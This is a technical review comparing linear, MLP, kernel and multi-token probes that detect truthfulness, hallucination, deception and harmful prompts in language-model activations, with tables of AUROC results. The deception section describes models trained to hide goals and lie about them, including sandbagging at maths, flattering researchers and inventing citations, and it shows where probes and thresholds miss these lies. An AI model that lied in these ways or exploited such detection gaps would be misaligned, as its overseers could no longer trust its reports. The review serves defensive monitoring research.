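In one of the more evenly matched recent comparisons, Aiersilan trained linear and MLP probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models were quantised to 4 bits per weight, instead of the usual 16, to fit on a small graphics card. Each dataset supplied both true and false answers, and the probes read the last token of the answer. The MLP had hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and both probes used the same optimiser, learning rate, weight penalty and number of training passes. Their AUROCs differed by at most 0.005 in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and by at most 0.010 in all 12.

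On simple statements about subjects such as capitals and chemical symbols, the linear probe and the MLP both had an AUROC of at least 0.998, but with a threshold of 0.5 the linear probe classified 91–96% of statements correctly and the MLP 98–99%. An AUROC that high means that another threshold would have separated the classes almost perfectly, so the linear probe's lower accuracy isn't evidence that the boundary between true and false statements is curved.

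HaluEval-QA was also too easy to show differences between the probes. A GPT-style model had written the dataset's wrong answers, and even a crude measure of how widely attention spread from the answer's last token in the first layer reached an AUROC of 0.87–0.94. Aiersilan suggests that attention narrows when the passage supplied with the question supports the answer, but differences in length or phrasing could have a similar effect.

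The bigger limitation is that each probe trained on only about 280 items, too few to learn much nonlinear structure in thousands of dimensions. But Lee, Seo and Lim also found that linear and nonlinear probes performed almost equally well, with at least 3,300 training examples per dataset. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the two kinds of probe perform about equally well on supplied answers in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

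*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, by Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, uses 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question, with a correct and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, a patient's description, a clinical note and colloquial English. Mishra and colleagues then asked four models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, whether the answer was medically correct. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on all four styles.

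The MLP's average gain of 0.037 comes from a newer protocol; an older one gave 0.023. The older protocol tested probes on the 100 questions held out of training for textbook prose, but on all 500 questions for the other styles, so a probe could be tested on a reworded version of a fact it had trained on. The newer protocol uses only the 100 held-out questions for every style.

The choice of layer may have changed as well. Mishra and colleagues say they compared the probes at one layer per model, but the linear scores in their older results match those they report elsewhere for the best layer in each model and style. The rise from 0.023 to 0.037 therefore can't be attributed to the held-out questions alone. Their finding that the two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in all but one of 16 combinations also comes from the older protocol, although they discuss it alongside the newer gain.

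In that one combination, Llama-3-8B on clinical notes, the MLP beat logistic regression by 0.059. But a mass-mean probe, which is linear, also beat logistic regression by 0.046, so much of the MLP's lead may come from a poorly fitted baseline. Mishra and colleagues fixed the logistic regression penalty at C = 1.0 and trained on 800 texts, far fewer than the 2,304 to 4,096 coordinates of each activation, while the MLP's training could stop early if its validation score stopped improving.

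This doesn't explain the whole gain. On textbook prose, the mass-mean probe scored 0.754, below logistic regression's 0.776, and the MLP scored 0.027 higher than logistic regression. A small nonlinear advantage may remain, though tuning the linear probe's penalty might remove it.

### Answers the models wrote

In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) tested probes on models' own answers. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 5,674 questions about short passages in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a Hindi-English mixture that many bilingual speakers type. Singh made the Hinglish texts by replacing some content words in the Hindi texts with English ones. The probes read either the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered, or the last token of the answer.

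The linear probe and a 64-unit MLP were within 0.010 AUROC of each other in 12 of the 18 tests. The two largest gaps were both on Mistral at the prompt token. There, the MLP had a higher AUROC than the linear probe on English text (0.785 vs. 0.755) but a much lower one on mixed text (0.699 vs. 0.893).

Which probe performed better depended on how balanced the labels were. The MLP did better in all ten tests where the rarer label made up at least 13% of the answers, and worse in all eight where it made up less than 6%. In the most extreme case, only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers counted as correct. Three-fold cross-validation leaves only 11 or 12 of those for training, few enough for an MLP to memorise easily. Singh also attributes Mistral's drop to overfitting.

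The setup also favoured the linear probe. Singh chose each layer by how well linear probes performed there, and describes giving extra weight to the rarer label only for the linear probe. The drop of 0.194 is a good reason for caution when training MLPs on scarce data, but we can learn little from it about how Mistral encodes truth.

The English results are stronger evidence for the MLP, which led in all six tests by an average of 0.011 AUROC. Its lead of 0.030 for Mistral at the prompt token is unlikely to be due to chance, because each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.014 and both probes scored the same answers. But tuning the linear probe might remove the MLP's lead. Singh describes no search over the linear probe's penalty, and Lee, Seo and Lim reversed an MLP lead of 0.015 by changing that setting.

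Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report the clearest gain from using an MLP. They scored individual tokens in generated text, using Claude 4 Sonnet's labels for invented names, dates and citations. The MLP raised AUROC from 0.902 to 0.953 on long factual replies and from 0.834 to 0.922 on TriviaQA, where it also raised recall at a 10% false-positive rate from 17% to 69%. It was slightly behind on medical replies.

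These gains may not come from the MLP's curved boundary. Liang and Wang trained the MLP with a four-part loss and searched automatically for the best layer, but they don't say whether they did the same for the linear probe. One part of the loss gives more weight to tokens that are hard for the probe to classify. Removing that part lowered AUROC by 0.372, about four times the MLP's largest lead over the linear probe.

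They also say that the language model stays frozen, but another part of the loss is meant to keep a version with LoRA adapters (small trainable additions to a model's weights) close to the original. If they trained such adapters, the activations changed during training, so the comparison wasn't only between two probes.

The reported accuracies are also doubtful. For every probe, accuracy and AUROC agree to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two such different measures. Combined with precision and recall, the linear probe's accuracy implies that 18% of the tokens in the long factual replies were hallucinated, while the MLP's implies only 9%, although the data should be the same for both. The accuracy column probably repeats the AUROCs by mistake, in which case the AUROCs may still be right.

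Lee, Seo and Lim think their results differ from Liang and Wang's because they scored whole supplied answers, while Liang and Wang scored tokens in free text. Singh's near-ties suggest that using generated answers isn't enough to give an MLP a large advantage. Scoring single tokens might give it one, because the same probe then has to work at both the start and the end of a name, where the activations may encode the evidence differently. Testing this would require tuning the linear probe and the MLP equally on the same tokens.

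### The results together

L, M and Q stand for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and cells with three values list them in that order. A positive difference means the MLP scored better. The samples are whole datasets, except in the medical rows, which give the number of test texts per model. The last four rows show differences calculated before rounding.

| Source and data | Models | Token read | Sample | Linear AUROC | MLP AUROC | Difference |
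|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan, TruthfulQA | L, M, Q | End of answer | 400 | 0.914, 0.904, 0.915 | 0.914, 0.908, 0.925 | 0, +0.004, +0.010 |
| Aiersilan, HaluEval-QA | L, M, Q | End of answer | 400 | 0.998, 0.998, 0.997 | 0.998, 0.998, 0.998 | 0, 0, +0.001 |
| Aiersilan, FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | L, M, Q | End of answer | 400 | 0.955, 0.960, 0.921 | 0.953, 0.959, 0.927 | −0.002, −0.001, +0.006 |
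| Aiersilan, simple facts | L, M, Q | End of answer | 400 | 1.000, 0.998, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.999, 1.000 | 0, +0.001, 0 |
| Lee, Seo and Lim, three datasets | Average of L, M, Q | End of answer | 4,135–20,000 | 0.952 | 0.952 | Within 0.002 in every case |
| Mishra and colleagues, textbook | Average of four | End of question | 200 | 0.780 | 0.807 | +0.027 |
| Mishra and colleagues, patient | Average of four | End of question | 1,000 | 0.755 | 0.766 | +0.011 |
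| Mishra and colleagues, clinical note | Average of four | End of question | 1,000 | 0.704 | 0.743 | +0.039 |
| Mishra and colleagues, colloquial | Average of four | End of question | 1,000 | 0.723 | 0.738 | +0.015 |
| Mishra and colleagues, all styles, held-out questions | Average of four | End of question | 200 per style | Not reported | Not reported | +0.037 |
| Singh, English | L, M, Q | End of prompt | 1,190 | 0.769, 0.755, 0.771 | 0.770, 0.785, 0.779 | +0.001, +0.030, +0.008 |
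| Singh, Hindi | L, M, Q | End of prompt | 2,242 | 0.956, 0.947, 0.968 | 0.961, 0.890, 0.965 | +0.005, −0.057, −0.003 |
| Singh, mixed | L, M, Q | End of prompt | 2,242 | 0.932, 0.893, 0.962 | 0.934, 0.699, 0.956 | +0.002, −0.194, −0.006 |
| Singh, English | L, M, Q | End of answer | 1,190 | 0.811, 0.894, 0.837 | 0.818, 0.903, 0.850 | +0.007, +0.009, +0.013 |
| Singh, Hindi | L, M, Q | End of answer | 2,242 | 0.973, 0.990, 0.983 | 0.976, 0.982, 0.954 | +0.003, −0.008, −0.029 |
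| Singh, mixed | L, M, Q | End of answer | 2,242 | 0.949, 0.977, 0.981 | 0.955, 0.966, 0.977 | +0.006, −0.011, −0.004 |
| Liang and Wang, long replies | Q | Each labelled token | Not reported | 0.902 | 0.953 | +0.051 |
| Liang and Wang, long replies, extended set | Q | Each labelled token | Not reported | 0.889 | 0.940 | +0.051 |
| Liang and Wang, medical replies | L | Each labelled token | Not reported | 0.965 | 0.955 | −0.010 |
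| Liang and Wang, TriviaQA | L | Each labelled token | Not reported | 0.834 | 0.922 | +0.089 |

All differences in the table are below 0.04 except Mistral's losses and Liang and Wang's gains. The MLP's small leads in the medical and English tests are consistent enough to take seriously, but both come from studies that apparently didn't tune the linear probe's penalty. Bhandari and colleagues found a larger MLP lead, but it isn't clear evidence of a nonlinear encoding either, because their label was a product of two features.

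Kernel probes, which White and colleagues tested on grammar, are missing from these comparisons. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses a kernel probe to detect motivated reasoning, a different target from truth. Its method, the Recursive Feature Machine, learns which differences between activations matter. The similarity of activations h and h′ is:

K(h, h′) = exp(−√((h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′)) / L)

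The constant L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. The method fits a kernel probe and measures how small changes to each training activation affect the probe's score. It then updates M to emphasise the directions that affect the score most, and refits the probe. If the score depends only on w·h, only movement along w changes it, so the updated M keeps only that direction. Applied to truth, the method could show whether a kernel probe beats a linear one and how many directions a good probe needs.

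### Truth, correctness and belief

A statement can be true without the model believing it, and a labelling method can mark a model's correct answer as wrong. Azaria and Mitchell describe their probe as detecting what the model "believes", but their labels record whether each statement is true. For example, they labelled "Kevin Durant is basketeer" true, taking "basketeer" as a rare word for a basketball player, but the probe scored it only 0.05. They suspect that OPT didn't know the word. If so, the low score may correctly reflect that OPT didn't believe the statement, even though the statement is true.

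Even labels that people agree on can be doubtful. Azaria and Mitchell also tested their probe on 245 statements written by OPT, where its best AUROC was 0.76. Three judges checked the statements and agreed about 98% of the time. They all marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" false, although Azaria and Mitchell point out that it is true in winter.

Marks and Tegmark avoided many such cases by using simple, uncontroversial statements. But almost everyone who knows the subject believes the true statements, so the probes could be detecting common belief rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate the two.

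Labels for generated answers can also be wrong because the scoring method rejects correct answers. Singh counts an answer as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer gives an F1 score of at least 0.5. Suppose the reference is "1912" and the model writes "It happened in 1912". One of the model's four words matches, so precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4, and the correct answer is labeled a hallucination. If a model answered Hindi questions in English, its correct answers would usually be mislabeled too. Both kinds of probe could then reach the same high score by detecting the answer's language instead of its truth.

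These differences in labels may also reflect different signals inside the model. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites earlier work in which truth probes transferred between similar tasks but failed on dissimilar ones. The researchers who did that earlier work concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness.

The medical probes may come closest to reading belief, because the prompt asks for the model's own verdict and the probe reads the activation just before the model answers. Mishra and colleagues also used the model's probability of answering "Yes" as a score. In the two larger models, this score's average AUROC was within 0.01 of the linear probe's. If both read the model's verdict, they will share its mistakes. The linear probe's AUROC of 0.78 on textbook questions may therefore partly reflect gaps in the models' medical knowledge, which would also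 limit an MLP reading the same verdict.

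## Deception

A deception probe has to detect when a model asserts something it believes to be false, whether or not the statement is false. When linear and MLP probes read the same token, neither is consistently better at detecting new kinds of lies, and the choice of training data matters much more. Probes that read many tokens and layers together sometimes do better than either, but the published experiments don't show whether this requires a nonlinear classifier.

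### The linear baseline

Much of the work on deception probes builds on a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They used each of a set of simple facts as the assistant's reply in two conversations. In the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message), they told the model to pretend to be an honest person in one conversation and a deceptive person in the other. They fitted logistic regression to the activations at one layer to predict which prompt they had used.

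Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* why the method leaves out the last five tokens of each reply. A sentence cut off at "The blue whale is the" could still turn out true or false, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction. To score a new reply, it averages over the reply's tokens.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probes in settings much richer than the facts used for training, including role-play, concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. They reported AUROCs above 0.96 and a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate.

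The recall figure was too high, and Cooney and colleagues could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The paper describes averaging the token scores within each ordinary reply and setting the threshold so that 1% of replies exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens did. With the threshold set as described, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The pooled threshold was evidently too low, perhaps because the ordinary replies with the highest averages were short and added few tokens to the pool. The correction leaves AUROC unchanged.

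In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by models that use tools, a linear probe detected falsified claims with an AUROC of 0.979. But it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs with a threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% with one set to flag 1%. The probe used the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from Gemini, so it could detect only falsehoods that GLM represented when processing Gemini's text.

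### What the training prompts contribute

Natarajan and colleagues tested which parts of this recipe matter. They trained 2,000 linear probes on Gemma-2-9B with different prompt pairs, sets of facts, layers and choices of tokens, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated the experiment on a larger model:

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
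| Honest and deceptive prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of the reply, since changing the instruction matters far more than changing the facts. But the percentages depend on how widely they varied each choice. On Gemma they tried only three layers, while their prompts included both plain instructions to be honest or dishonest and detailed descriptions of 16 types of deception. All 2,000 probes were linear, so the result can't show whether the choice of prompt matters more than the type of classifier.

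In a separate comparison on ten test sets, the original prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair of new prompts raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each test set raised it to 0.797. But linear probes trained on part of each test set scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten sets. A linear boundary could therefore separate the lies from the honest replies in those nine sets, although training on simple facts did not produce it.

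The 0.797 figure is optimistic because the prompts were chosen using the test labels. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a test set, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The advantage of matching prompts to lies is therefore partly real. They also generated a test set for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe beat the original probe on 12 of these sets but was among the three best on only eight.

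In one test of a probe for intent, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may respond to a conflict between the answer and the role, which called for protecting the company. The original probe's AUROC was 0.374 on the wider set of factual questions that included this example. Prompts about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697.

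### Many linear directions

A single direction might seem inadequate if lies take several forms inside a model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for additional directions in six Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including two that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers used a logistic probe on the last token to distinguish the two kinds of argument.

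Probe accuracy was close to chance in the 1.5-billion-parameter models, about 80% in the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter ones, and over 90% in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version. Differences in what the models know could explain part of this trend. A small model that doesn't know which answer is right can't represent that it is arguing for the wrong one. Boxo and colleagues didn't check what each model believed.

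They then used iterative null-space projection, which fits a linear probe, removes its direction from every activation, fits another probe to what is left, and repeats until accuracy falls to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in both the 14-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version.

The number of rounds depends on which direction the method removes each time, so these counts are weaker evidence about the models than they appear to be. Removing the mass-mean direction once would reduce logistic regression to guessing, as in Lee, Seo and Lim's hallucination experiment. A logistic probe's direction usually differs from the mass-mean direction, so removing the probe's direction leaves some of the difference between the class averages for the next round.

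A linear probe can use 100 useful directions at once, because the sum of the scores along them is still a weighted sum of the coordinates. Choosing weights that work for lies outside the training set is harder.

### Seven probes on Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues introduced in 2025, collects lies that open models told in six kinds of situation. Moustafa and colleagues used four of them:

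- **Convincing Game:** a model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- **Gender Secret:** a model fine-tuned to assume the user's gender denies knowing it.
- **Harm-Pressure Choice:** a model gives a wrong answer to a question about biosecurity or cybersecurity when the context is harmful, after answering correctly elsewhere.
- **Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report:** a model denies knowing how to do something hazardous when it does know.

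They trained most of their probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate collection of honest and deceptive replies. Each cell below gives two AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the first from a layer 66% of the way through the model and the second from one 20% of the way through. The last column averages over both layers and all four sets:

| Probe | Convincing Game | Gender Secret | Harm-Pressure Choice | Knowledge Report | Average |
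|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.56, 0.40 | 0.31, 0.64 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Quadratic, low rank | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.38, 0.47 | 0.38, 0.52 | 0.12, 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Truth and negation directions | 0.80, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.41 | 0.32, 0.64 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Mass-mean | 0.44, 0.62 | 0.50, 0.44 | 0.31, 0.62 | 0.19, 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Null-space projection | 0.82, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.41 | 0.31, 0.64 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.47 |
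| Logistic, after a follow-up question | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.29, 0.43 | 0.44, 0.47 | 0.12, 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Logistic, after a follow-up question, trained on the test set's other half | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.82, 0.75 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.93 |

The 0.93 in the last row is a ceiling, the score a linear probe reaches when its training data matches the test. It isn't directly comparable with the 0.47 for ordinary logistic regression, because the two probes use different tokens. The ordinary probe averages over the reply's tokens. For the ceiling, Moustafa and colleagues added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", then applied the probe to the final token.

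The probe in the row above it is a fairer comparison because it is also logistic and reads the same follow-up token, but was trained on DolusChat. Changing the training data raised the average from 0.41 to 0.93, while replacing logistic regression with a quadratic probe lowered it from 0.47 to 0.42. This suggests that the main problem is failed transfer. In two of the four sets, the ceiling probe separated lies from honest replies perfectly, so a more flexible probe could not do better on that token.

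The ceiling doesn't prove that the model represents deception linearly, because a probe trained and tested on one set might succeed by recognising phrases or topics peculiar to that set's lies. Moustafa and colleagues also didn't train a quadratic probe within each test set, which could have done better on Harm-Pressure Choice, where the linear ceiling was only 0.75–0.82. Faulty labels may partly explain that low ceiling. Cooney and colleagues had another model check this set's labels for Llama-3.3-70B, and its judgements differed from 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels.

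### When AUROC falls far below 0.5

On the Knowledge Report set, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.13 at the deeper layer. It rated the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie in 87% of pairs, so its scores separate the two well but in the wrong direction. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.87, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know to reverse them.

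Moustafa and colleagues call this "anti-transfer" and argue that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. But the probe could have learned a simpler cue, such as invented details, if those set the lies apart in training. It would then classify a flat denial of knowledge as honest and a detailed answer as deceptive. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

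Reversed signals also make average AUROCs misleading. In a similar experiment on Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe scored 0.54 on the Knowledge Report set and the logistic probe scored 0.35. This gap accounts for most of the quadratic probe's higher average in that model. But the quadratic probe did not find a stronger signal, since 0.54 is close to chance and the logistic probe would score 0.65 if its outputs were reversed.

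### The FIBS dataset

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to improve transfer with far more training data. Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, each covering a different topic or kind of conversation. All its lies are contextual falsehoods, which a reader can recognize from the transcript or common knowledge as contradicting what the model believes. For example, an assistant might misreport the result of a tool it has just used. The dataset excludes introspective falsehoods, which a reader can identify only by knowing more about the model, such as whether it really has the goal it denies.

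Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because one label works for every competent model. About 76% of FIBS consists of existing examples with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an answer. Another 18% comes from models that lied in games, under pressure or while continuing a disreputable character's conversation. The rest covers special cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using Claude Fable 5 as the reference.

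They trained four probes on activations from six layers:

| Probe | What it reads | Parameters for Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token, with a separate probe for each layer | 24,582 |
| MLP | Last token, with a separate probe for each layer | 6.3 million |
| Covariance | All tokens of the last exchange, with the layers joined | 3.2 million |
| Axial | All tokens of the last exchange, with attention across tokens and then across layers | 7.3 million |

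The linear and MLP probes average their scores over the six layers. The covariance probe builds on Goodfire's pooling method, and the axial probe is a small transformer.

On held-out FIBS examples from Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance and axial probes reached AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.998, while single-layer MLP probes averaged 0.956 and linear ones 0.925. The follow-up questions may explain part of this gap. The reply "Yes, I answered accurately" is true after an honest answer and a lie after a dishonest one, while "No" reverses both. Whether the reply is a lie is therefore another product label, which a linear probe can detect only if the language model has already combined the reply with what came before. The linear probes' average of 0.925 suggests that the model has mostly done this.

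Poor fitting probably also explains some of the gap. Hollinsworth and colleagues searched over the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The losses of both the linear probe and the MLP were still falling at the highest learning rate they tried, so a wider search would probably have improved both.

On SHADE-Arena, an outside test with tool-using models, the four probes scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other on all the larger models except Kimi K3. On Kimi K3, the linear probe scored 0.89, the MLP 0.94 and the other two 0.98. The MLP's score may be too low, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used settings chosen on a Qwen model. On FIBS examples from Kimi K3, the best settings in their search raised the MLP's AUROC from 0.917 to 0.946.

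At a 1% false-positive rate, the covariance probe had the highest recall of the four probes on five models, the axial probe on two, and the MLP and linear probes on one each. The linear probe had the highest recall on Nemotron-3 Ultra, one of the largest models tested.

Probes improved with more training data, up to the full set of about 153,000 rows. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four probes on each of three models, using either 39,000 rows or the full set. AUROC was higher with the full set in all 12 cases, and the gain was clearly above zero in nine. Most gains were 0.01 or less. The largest was 0.175, for the MLP on Kimi K3, but they trained only one MLP on 39,000 rows for that model, so a bad run could account for much of the gain.

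### Lies that the transcript can't reveal

The FIBS probes also detected some introspective falsehoods. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China about politically sensitive topics and used another model to identify the most deceptive and most truthful answers. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest.

The thresholds transferred less well. With thresholds set to flag 5% of honest FIBS examples, the covariance and axial probes caught every deceptive answer from Kimi K3, the MLP caught 43% and the linear probe 17%. None of the probes flagged an honest answer. The linear probe ranked the answers almost perfectly but needed a lower threshold. An operator could set that threshold only with examples of the new kind of answer.

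In another test, a hint pushed models to change answers they had given consistently without it. The covariance and axial probes had higher AUROCs than the linear and MLP probes, which used only the last token. The linear and MLP probes detected at most 42% of the lies on any model when the model's reasoning was hidden. The axial probe detected 53–97% on all but the two weakest models, with false-positive rates of 0–7%. Using more of the exchange improved detection more than adding hidden units to a last-token probe.

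### Hidden goals

Cooney and colleagues found much weaker results on models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They tested a probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' and a new one that reads the model's yes-or-no answer token after it is asked "did you lie in the last message?" Both had median AUROCs of 0.75 on these models, compared with 0.91 and 0.87 respectively on prompted lies. Their search for the best classifier included an MLP, so allowing a nonlinear boundary was not enough to solve the problem. But they chose the classifier using prompted lies, so a different choice might have done better on hidden goals.

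The two probes probably failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to keep the user's gender secret, the first probe still did badly, so it may be unable to detect that kind of lie. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning the model caused the probe's later drop in performance.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of the same models and one of their own, called Bird Labs after the fictional company it promotes. Each model denied either its own hidden goal, which was a lie, or a goal it didn't have, which was honest. They hid the model's reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" The last column uses the model's own probability of answering "No" instead of "Yes" to that question:

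| Hidden behaviour | Linear | MLP | Covariance | Axial | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
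| Assumes the user is female | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| **Median** | **0.90** | **0.89** | **0.90** | **0.91** | **0.91** |

The four probes and the model's own answer have almost the same median AUROC. These AUROCs are much higher than those Cooney and colleagues found, but recall is still modest. At a 2% false-positive rate, the axial probe detected a median of 40% of the lies, and the model's own answer detected 39%.

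The own-answer score is nearly a linear probe. A language model rescales its final activation, then scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the result. The difference between its scores for "No" and "Yes" is therefore also a weighted sum, with weights learned during the model's training. On the two gender models, the own-answer score reached 0.97 and 0.96, while the best trained probes reached 0.90 and 0.83. A linear readout of the final activation captured information that the trained probes missed, so a lack of flexibility doesn't explain their lower scores.

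All four probes came close to failing on the model that underperforms at maths, with the axial probe reaching an AUROC of 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it directly. When they showed it a maths question and its own answer before asking, AUROC rose to 93%.

Another explanation for that result is that the earlier answer puts evidence of the hidden behaviour into the transcript, which makes the later denial more like the contextual falsehoods in the training data. The probe's success with that evidence present doesn't show what the model believed without it. But Hollinsworth and colleagues had kept only lies where the model's hidden reasoning revealed the goal, which is some evidence that the model knew about it.

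The Bird Labs model offers a better test of whether a probe tracks what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to promote the company to enterprise customers but not to free users, and one line of the system prompt specified the type of user. The axial probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free users, where they were true. The true denials still tended to score higher than denials of unrelated goals (AUROC 0.75), so the probe also responded to something other than lying.

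### Better data or a more expressive probe?

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their axial probe with the follow-up probe from Cooney and colleagues on the seven shared hidden-goal models. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, and the follow-up probe had 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues' single-layer linear probes, also trained on FIBS, scored 0.74–0.86 at the four deeper layers. They attribute 0.09 of the 0.19 gap to the axial probe's design when they compare it with the best of those layers, and the whole gap when they compare it with the worst.

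The axial probe's advantage here may come from the tokens it can use rather than from its greater expressiveness. In this test, the models' reasoning was visible and there was no follow-up question. The axial probe had access to the whole final exchange, potentially including reasoning that mentioned the hidden goal, while the linear probes used only the last token. With the reasoning hidden and a follow-up question added, the medians were 0.91 for the axial probe and 0.90 for linear probes averaged over layers.

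Comparing the covariance probe with a linear probe that reads the same tokens and layers would show how much the nonlinearity adds. Part of the covariance probe takes a weighted sum of the average activation across all six layers, which is nearly such a linear probe, and researchers could train that part alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues report four probes but not this comparison, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.98 on Kimi K3 could come from the extra tokens, the joined layers or the nonlinearity.

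The case for better data is stronger, but adding variety hasn't reliably helped. Moustafa and colleagues found that training on a mixture of fabrication, omission and exaggeration was not the best choice for any test set. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied prompts from Natarajan and colleagues on 31 models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Drawing 39,000 rows of FIBS from 28 families instead of 14 changed average AUROC on SHADE-Arena by at most 0.005, although a broader set of tests might have shown a larger benefit.

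Training a deception detector on examples that closely resemble the lies of interest probably helps more than using a more complex classifier on the same token. If such examples aren't available, a probe that uses the whole exchange is a reasonable second choice, since it did better on Kimi K3 and on the hint test. Either way, the operator needs honest replies from the intended setting to choose the threshold.

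## Harmful requests and sycophancy

Nonlinear probes recognise harmful requests slightly better than linear ones do. The average gain is less than one point of F1, and choosing a better layer can remove much of it. The available comparisons for sycophancy are too few and too indirect to show which kind of probe detects it better.

### Four classifiers on WildGuardMix

Oldfield and colleagues compared their truncated polynomial, which adds higher powers to a linear probe, with three other classifiers. They used 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts from WildGuardMix, each labelled harmful or harmless. They averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens at one layer and gave every classifier the same average, so pooling can't explain the differences in the classifiers' results.

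The fitting was also fairer than in most of the truth experiments. They kept a fifth of the training prompts for validation, which left about 69,000 for fitting, or about 13 for each of the 5,376 coordinates in Gemma-3-27B's activations. They tuned the linear probe over six values of C, from 0.001 to 100, and each MLP over 27 combinations of settings. The MLP had about as many parameters as the polynomial, roughly 1.4 million on Gemma.

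These are the F1 scores on the test prompts, in per cent, averaged over five random seeds:

| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Fifth-order polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe on all four models, by 0.04 to 1.35 points. The MLP and bilinear probes each beat the linear probe on three. Averaged over the four models, the gain over the linear probe was 0.9 points for the polynomial probe and 0.5 for each of the other two.

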